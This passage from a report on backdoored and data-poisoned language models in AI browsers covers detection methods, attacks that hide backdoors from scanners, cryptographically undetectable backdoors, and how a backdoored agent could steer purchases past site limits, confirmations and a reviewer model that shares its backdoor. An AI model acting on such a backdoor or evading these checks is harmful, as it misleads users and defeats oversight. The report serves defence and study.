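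The researchers ranked 518 groups of test prompts for each model to see whether subjects related to its trigger came out on top. On a scale where 1 is a perfect top ten, the eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. But the groups included a few subjects close to the triggers, which the researchers had added by hand because they believed any large collection would contain them. Testing a shopping agent this way would require prompts covering thousands of brands and products.

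Attackers can try to make a backdoored model look normal on clean inputs. Hughes and colleagues trained some of their models to match the original model's activations except when the trigger was present. Where this training didn't ruin the model, a backdoor that made it write in a hostile tone still worked about 68% of the time. A backdoor for harmful answers mostly failed, working about 9% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues found that similar training could not hide a backdoor from their method without weakening the backdoor.

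### Adapters and probes

An adapter is easier to examine than a whole model because its few weights contain everything that changed. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, monitor what happens inside an adapter as it processes each prompt. They found that a trigger causes a sharp spike in activation at a few tokens, and that the spike is clearest in the parts of the adapter that vary least on clean prompts. Their method watches the steadiest 5% of these parts. If $M$ is the highest activation in one of them and $\bar{a}$ is the average over the prompt, the score is

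$$s = M \log\left(1 + \frac{M}{\bar{a}}\right)$$

which is large when the activation is both strong and concentrated. Across tests on 75 backdoored adapters, the method rejected 98.49% of prompts that contained a trigger, with a small error rate on clean ones.

*LoRAScan* blocks suspicious prompts while the adapter is in use, but doesn't test whether the adapter itself is safe. PEFTGuard, an earlier tool, tests the adapter with a classifier trained on clean and backdoored adapters. Such classifiers may not work well on larger models. Khilar cites a study in which one perfectly separated clean adapters from backdoored ones for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but did only somewhat better than chance for a 7-billion-parameter model.

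Linear probes apply a similar idea to a whole model. A probe adds up the model's activations with fixed weights and gives a warning if the total is too high. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes on backdoored models scored a triggered prompt above a clean one more than 99% of the time. Some worked even though their developers had used only general pairs of contrasting statements, without the trigger. But researchers had planted these backdoors in a controlled setting, and an attacker who knew about the probe might train the model to avoid it.

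A probe can detect a trigger only when someone enters it, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for testing it before release. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's activations to find the situation that triggers a known bad behaviour. This worked for simple backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

### Who could run these tests

| Method | What the tester needs | Who could use it |
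|---|---|---|
| Trigger extraction (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The model's files | The provider, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Comparison of answers (Sun and colleagues) | Outputs and token probabilities from the model and its base | The provider, or a customer or auditor with access to both |
| *Watch the Weights* | Both sets of weights and representative clean tasks | The provider, or a browser maker that fine-tunes an open model |
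| Comparison of weights (Khilar) | Both sets of weights and about five clean fine-tuned versions | The same, or an auditor with all these files |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The model's activations, a clean public model and varied prompts | The provider, or an auditor with the weights |
| *LoRAScan* | The adapter, its base model and some clean prompts | Whoever runs the adapter |
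| Probes | Activations while the model is in use | Whoever runs the model |

A browser maker that sends pages to another company's model can do almost none of this. Mozilla, for example, can prompt the chatbots it offers in Firefox, but it can't inspect their weights or activations. Even comparing answers requires the base model, which commercial providers seldom offer. A browser maker in this position has to rely on the provider's tests or ask for an outside audit as a condition of the contract.

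An outside researcher could in principle scan an on-device model such as Gemini Nano for backdoors, but would first have to convert the files into a form that exposes the model's activations. The researcher also might not know what Google used as the starting point for each version.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems are hard to solve.

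One version applies to any classifier and uses a digital signature, like those that protect software updates. The trainer treats part of each input as a message $m$ and another part as a signature $s$, and changes the classifier $f$ to

$$f'(m, s) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ f(m, s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A tester would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the two classifiers differ. The attacker has the private key and can produce as many signatures as they like. This hides the backdoor from someone who can only query the model, though inspecting its workings might reveal the part that checks signatures.

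Another version hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but tampers with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for certain simple networks with randomly chosen features. The proofs assume two mathematical problems, Continuous LWE and sparse PCA, are hard to solve.

AI systems broke or weakened several cryptographic schemes in 2026, so it is reasonable to ask whether these assumptions still hold. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said the US government's new post-quantum standards were unaffected.

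The signature-based version probably survives all this, because it needs only one secure signature scheme and the new standards include several. Neither announcement reports an attack on Continuous LWE or sparse PCA. Continuous LWE seems the more exposed of the two, because its hardness rests on lattice problems, an area where Anthropic has also recently published papers. Even if both assumptions failed, some backdoors would remain undetectable. Khilar cites later work by Bogdanov and colleagues, who constructed backdoors for a class of deep networks and showed that a tester couldn't detect them even with unlimited computing power and all the weights.

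Scanners can still be useful, because these proofs concern an attacker who controls how the weights are made. Someone who plants web pages or browsing records has to rely on the developer's training to teach the model the trigger. Khilar summarises an argument by Kaneko that this rules out cryptographic triggers, because ordinary training couldn't teach a model a trigger as hard to recognise as a valid signature. A defender with the weights should be able to reconstruct any trigger that a model can learn from poisoned examples in ordinary training. The argument doesn't show that reconstruction would take little compute, and it doesn't apply to a dishonest supplier of base models.

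The proofs also don't rule out removing a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025) that this is possible for some simple kinds of function, though not for language models.

### Removing a backdoor

Ordinary training on clean data removes some backdoors but leaves others almost untouched, so researchers have looked for more direct methods, such as pruning. Pruning deletes parts of the model in the hope that the backdoor occupies only a few of them. Hughes and colleagues pruned all their models and measured general ability with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

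| Backdoor | What they removed | Attack success rate | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Nothing | 21% | about 58% |
| Harmful answers | Half of the attention heads | 10% | 43–45% |
| Harmful answers | Half of the MLP layers | 7% | 43–45% |
| Harmful answers | Half of all weights | 2% | 30% |
| Hostile tone | Nothing | 46% | 58% |
| Hostile tone | Half of the heads or layers | 26% | 44% |
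| Hostile tone | 90% | 61–81% | 24% |

Attention heads and MLP layers are the two main kinds of component in a language model. Pruning weakened the backdoor for harmful answers faster than it reduced the model's general ability, but no browser maker would accept the loss of ability. The hostile tone was no easier to remove than general knowledge, and it became more common once the model had lost most of its other abilities.

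More selective pruning requires knowing which parts of the model cause the backdoor, and these may differ from the parts that reveal it. Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the detection method had examined, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found something similar in models that switched language when given a trigger. Some internal features indicated almost perfectly whether the trigger was present, but did not necessarily control the switching. Suppressing features elsewhere in the model stopped the switching.

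Adversarial training helps only if the developer's search for inputs that cause bad behaviour finds the trigger, and in *Sleeper Agents* it sometimes backfired. Latent adversarial training changes the model's activations instead of its input. If $h(x)$ stands for the activations on a prompt $x$, the developer trains the weights to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x \left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(\theta;\, h(x) + \delta\big)\right]$$

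The inner part finds the small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the model behave worst, and the outer part trains the model to behave well despite that change. The developer doesn't have to guess the trigger, because changing the activations may put the model in the same state that the trigger would. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted form of this training removed backdoors better than earlier methods in the models tested. The developer still has to specify what counts as bad behaviour, which is easier for harmful answers than for recommending a slightly worse water filter.

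If a scanner has recovered the trigger, the developer can use unlearning, which trains the model to respond normally to inputs that contain the trigger. Ordinary clean data lacks such examples. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger. The developer can then use the description to repair the model.

The surest remedy is to go back to a copy of the model saved before the poison entered, remove the bad data and repeat the training from there. For poisoned browsing records, this may mean repeating only the agent training, which takes far less compute than pretraining. For poisoned web pages, it could mean starting almost from scratch. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered randomly through the pretraining data, the model will have trained on about 100 of them when pretraining is 40% complete. Souly and colleagues found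 that 100 were too few to implant the gibberish backdoor they tested, so a copy saved around that point might be usable. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the model reaches 100 after only 4% of pretraining.

### Checking that the backdoor has gone

A developer who knows the trigger can test the repaired model with it, but a limited test can't prove the attack success rate is zero. If the backdoor fails to appear in $n$ independent tests, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about $3/n$. After 300 such tests, the limit is about 1%. If users encounter the trigger 100,000 times, the agent could still misbehave up to 1,000 times.

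The tests also need to include variations on the trigger, because unlearning one phrase may leave others active. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could set off the same harmful responses. The developer should repeat the tests after any later training, because a weakened backdoor can partly recover, as one did in Cui and colleagues' experiment.

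When the trigger is unknown, a clean test result after treatment may mean that the treatment worked or that the test missed the backdoor. To learn more, the developer could have a separate team secretly plant a backdoor in a copy of the model, then apply the same treatment to the copy and check whether the planted backdoor disappears. If it remains, the developer has good reason to distrust the treatment. Even if it disappears, the attacker's backdoor may have survived, especially if it entered during pretraining and the team planted its own by fine-tuning.

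## Limiting what a poisoned model can do in the browser

Filters miss some poisoned data, and a clean test result can't prove that a backdoor is gone. Hu and colleagues therefore prefer checking each action before the agent's software carries it out, which works whatever the trigger is. They suggest giving the agent only the access it needs, isolating it from the rest of the computer, and having a person or another model approve risky steps. They did not test these measures.

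In an AI browser, checks on actions can stop purchases, bank transfers, messages and data leaks. They can't stop a summary that leaves out a product's faults or a recommendation that favours one brand, because the model produces these just by writing text. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of an apartment listing whose hidden text makes a model recommend a worse apartment. A planted bias could have the same result, and if the user then rents the apartment without the agent's help, the browser has no action to block. The checks also miss failures to act, such as a scam detector that gives no warning about a fake shop.

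### Defences built for prompt injection

Browser makers designed most of these measures against prompt injection, which Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls the primary new threat to agentic browsers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes prompt injection as unlikely ever to be fully solved. The makers therefore assume that the model will sometimes misbehave, and they limit the damage it can do. Those limits also apply when a backdoor causes the misbehaviour.

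Measures that look for injected instructions are much less useful against a backdoor. Chrome scans each page the agent sees for such instructions, and Perplexity built BrowseSafe to defend Comet against them, but both have little to detect if the trigger is an ordinary brand name. Training a model to ignore commands on web pages has the same limitation. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports that prompt injections succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in internal tests of the Claude in Chrome browser extension. Because that figure measures only prompt injections, it can't be used to estimate the risk from a backdoor.

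### Limits on sites and accounts

Browsers normally keep websites apart, so a page in one tab can't read the user's email in another. An agent can bypass this separation by reading the email and typing its contents into another site. In 2025, Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* showed that an attacker could use Comet's assistant to get past long-standing web protections like this one. Comet's agents can act inside email, banking and work accounts where the user is already signed in, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*.

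Chrome limits each task to relevant sites. In the design Parker describes, the browser keeps one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate gating function, which doesn't see untrusted page content, must approve any addition to either list. If a page contains an ad from an unrelated site, Chrome hides the ad from the model, which also leaves an attacker fewer places to put a trigger. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

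When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome allows only known public addresses, because an address can carry private data in its text. This rule is fixed in the browser's code, so it doesn't depend on the model following it. By contrast, Boisvert and colleagues' redirected agent was given its list of approved sites only as a written instruction, which it apparently didn't follow.

Other products ask the user to approve the sites they visit. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, asks by default before visiting each new site, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. In its manual mode, Claude in Chrome presents a plan listing the sites it will use and asks again before going elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

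A browser can also keep the agent out of the user's accounts. Atlas had a logged-out mode, in which the agent used none of the browser's existing cookies and was not signed in to any site, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. The cloud browser keeps its cookies separate from those on the user's computer. But once the user signs in to a site there, the site stays signed in until the login expires or the user clears it. A backdoored agent could therefore misuse an account that the user signed in to for an earlier, unrelated task.

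Several products hide passwords from the model. Chrome asks the user before signing in with a saved password, and its model has no direct access to the password. In the cloud browser, another model first checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user then types the password into a separate form that the browsing model can't see. These measures keep a backdoored model from leaking those passwords, but it can still misuse an account that is already signed in.

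### Confirmations and a second model

Chrome requires the user's approval before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites, which it identifies from a fixed list. Parker says the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, payments and messages, and either ask permission or have the user complete the step. The pause isn't guaranteed, because some of the checks that trigger it rely on models, which can make mistakes. ChatGPT's cloud browser also asks before payments, bookings and other actions that are hard to reverse, even on sites the user has already allowed.

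Claude in Chrome may be stricter. As of August 2026, its permissions guide prohibits purchases and financial transactions in every mode. However, the safety page from November omits purchases from its list of prohibited actions and includes them among the things the user remains responsible for, so it is unclear whether the ban still applies.

Google has also added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether each action serves the user's stated goal before Chrome carries it out. If an action doesn't, the critic blocks it and returns the reason to the main model, which can then change its plan. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user. The critic receives only a description of the proposed action, without unfiltered web content, so an attacker can't easily use a page to manipulate it.

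### One purchase through all the layers

Suppose a user who is signed in to a shop asks Chrome's agent for a replacement water filter under $40. The model has a backdoor that makes it choose one seller's filter when a particular brand name appears on the page. The table compares three things the backdoor might do, on the assumption that each check works as designed.

| Check | Chooses a $90 filter | Chooses a worse $38 filter | Sends the user's address to an unknown site |
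|---|---|---|---|
| Scan for injected instructions | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Limits on sites | Allow it | Allow it | Probably block it |
| Protection of passwords | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Second model | Blocks it if it sees the price | Probably allows it | Probably blocks it |
| Confirmation before payment | Stops it if the user checks the price | Stops it only if the user knows the filter is worse | Not involved |

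The site limits don't prevent either purchase because the shop is honest and relevant to the task. If the attacker ran a separate shop, the gating function might reject it, but the shop could easily look relevant if it sold water filters. Signing the agent out would prevent it from paying with a stored card, though it could still add items to the basket for the user to buy later.

The $38 filter is the hardest to catch because it meets every condition the user stated. Detecting that a better filter was available would require the product pages, which the critic isn't given. The $690 shoes that Muhamed and colleagues' agent chose would be much easier to catch. An attacker who expects these checks would therefore do better to plant small, plausible changes, which could still make money if the model had enough users.

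Data leaks are easier to stop only when the data has to leave the permitted sites. A backdoored agent could still leak the user's address by putting it in a public review on the shop's own site. Chrome might show a confirmation prompt before the agent posts the review, and the critic should detect that the review is unrelated to the user's request.

### Guards tested on backdoored agents

Browser makers haven't published tests of these layers against backdoors. The closest evidence comes from Boisvert and colleagues, who ran two general-purpose guards alongside their poisoned agents. The guards inspected what the agent read and did, and ended the task if they flagged anything. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded.

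| Poisoned agent | No guard | LlamaFirewall | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, environment poisoning | 91.65% | 84.55% | 92.73% |
| WebArena, direct poisoning | 100% | 93.94% | 95.15% |
| τ-Bench, either kind of poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first test, LlamaFirewall prevented only about one attack in 13. Attacks succeeded slightly more often with Granite Guardian than with no guard, but the difference is small enough to be chance. This should have been the easier of the two web tests, because the trigger contained openly suspicious instructions to AI agents. LlamaFirewall missed most of them even with its prompt injection filter on.

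Boisvert and colleagues say these guards failed for the same reason that screening the training data did: an action is harmful only in context. The guards weren't set up to compare actions with the user's goal. LlamaFirewall's filters looked for injected instructions, insecure code and hidden characters, while Granite Guardian looked for jailbreaks and for harmful or unethical content. LlamaFirewall also offers a component that compares an agent's reasoning with the user's goal, but the researchers didn't list it among the filters.

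Chrome's critic does compare actions with the user's goal, so it might do better than these guards. Showing it more of the page would help it detect a bad choice, but would also expose it to injected instructions and to any trigger on the page.

### A reviewer with the same backdoor

The critic is "built with Gemini", as is the agent it reviews. In Claude in Chrome's automatic mode, Claude reviews the agent's actions. One setting in the cloud browser lets ChatGPT decide whether a site is safe. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining data behind a whole family of models, the agent and its reviewer could both have the backdoor.

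The poison would make the reviewer fail only if the trigger reached it and the poison had taught it to approve the action. The trigger is less likely to reach a reviewer that sees no page content, but a brand name in the user's request or in the description of the action could still get through. A backdoor that makes a model click on a certain product may have no effect on a model that only answers yes or no. The poisoned statements that Hu and colleagues used could be more dangerous here, because they present the malicious command as normal practice, and a reviewer that had learned this might approve it. No published experiment seems to have tested an agent and a reviewer with the same poison.

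The value of several layers depends on whether they fail together. Let $a$ be the chance that the agent attempts a bad purchase when it sees the trigger, $m$ the chance that the reviewer misses it, and $u$ the chance that the user then approves it. The chance of a bad purchase is

$$P = a\,m\,u$$

With invented values of $a = 0.9$, $m = 0.2$ and $u = 0.5$, the result is 9%. If the reviewer has the same backdoor and misses every attempt ($m = 1$), it rises to 45%. If the user also approves everything ($u = 1$), it reaches 90%, the same as with no checks. The software developer Simon Willison worried that OpenAI's talk of "defense in depth" for Atlas would create a false sense of security, since some attacks would still get through.

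A reviewer model from a different company would be less likely to share the backdoor, though both companies might have trained on the same poisoned pages. Fixed rules, such as a list of permitted sites, have no learned weights to poison.

### Approval by habit and the cost of caution

Confirmation prompts work only if people read them. SiliconANGLE (2025), reporting on the pilot of Claude in Chrome, warned that "automation bias" eventually makes the prompts less effective as users stop paying attention. A backdoor that rarely activates makes this worse, because someone who has approved hundreds of correct purchases has little reason to study the next one. The browser makers' safety documents don't report how often users approve harmful actions.

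Frequent false alarms could encourage the habit. If a task takes 30 actions and a reviewer wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, the chance of at least one interruption is

$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26$$

or about one task in four. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce this to about 3%, but a less sensitive reviewer would probably miss more attacks.

Some products have relaxed their limits over time. According to OpenAI, the cloud browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments in July 2026. By November it could do both, with the user's confirmation for payments. The 2025 pilot of Claude in Chrome blocked financial sites, but the extension now asks permission before opening them. These changes make the agents more useful, but they also increase what a backdoored model could do.

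ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode sets much stricter limits, and users lose agent mode, live web access and several other functions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The mode is meant to stop private data from leaking, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it will, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports. A backdoored model in Lockdown Mode could still give slanted answers.

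### What users can do

The surest way to avoid harmful clicks is not to use the agent for tasks that involve money or private accounts. People who do use it can reduce the risk in several ways:

- **Separate the accounts.** Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile with no access to banking, health or government accounts. ChatGPT's desktop application has a built-in browser that keeps its own logins, whereas its Chrome extension can use the ones in the user's normal profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.
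- **Keep approvals switched on.** The cloud browser has an "Always allow" setting for websites, which OpenAI advises against. Claude in Chrome has a mode that skips approvals and automatic checks. Its newer side panel reviews actions automatically by default, so users who want to approve each step have to choose the manual mode.
- **Give precise instructions.** OpenAI recommends narrow requests as a defence against injection. A budget, a size and a model number won't deactivate a backdoor, but they give the user and any reviewing model something to compare with the agent's choice.
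- **Check the order on the shop's own page.** The agent's description of a purchase comes from the same model that may have made the wrong choice.

Important recommendations are worth checking by asking another company's model or reading a few sources directly, since confirmation requests will not reveal a bias.

Turning off "On-device AI" in Chrome removes any backdoor in Gemini Nano, but it may weaken the browser's scam detection, and it doesn't affect auto browse.

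### What organisations can do

An organisation can enforce limits that its employees can't relax. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains how administrators can disable browser use entirely or block all sites except those they approve. They can also control uploads and downloads, turn off automatic review, and stop employees from saving permanent approvals. An administrator could bypass the organisation's basic restrictions by accident, because the system applies policies from top to bottom and a policy set to stop after a match skips everything below it. This is a good reason to preview the result for an affected employee, as OpenAI recommends.

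Anthropic lets administrators of team and enterprise accounts restrict Claude in Chrome to approved sites or switch it off for everyone. Chrome has an administrator policy that prevents the browser from downloading its on-device model.

Google's paid Chrome Enterprise Premium applies an organisation's data-loss prevention rules to agents as well as to people, according to *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026). These rules can block attempts to transfer sensitive information, and an agent can't open records that its user isn't authorised to see. Neither control would stop a backdoored agent from choosing the wrong supplier on a permitted site, so a company that lets agents place orders still needs a person to compare each order with the original request.

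Withdrawing a backdoored model would not reverse a payment or recover data the agent had already sent out, so records of the agent's actions would be useful. Chrome's history labels pages that the agent opened in the background, which could help a company find the orders and messages it needs to check.
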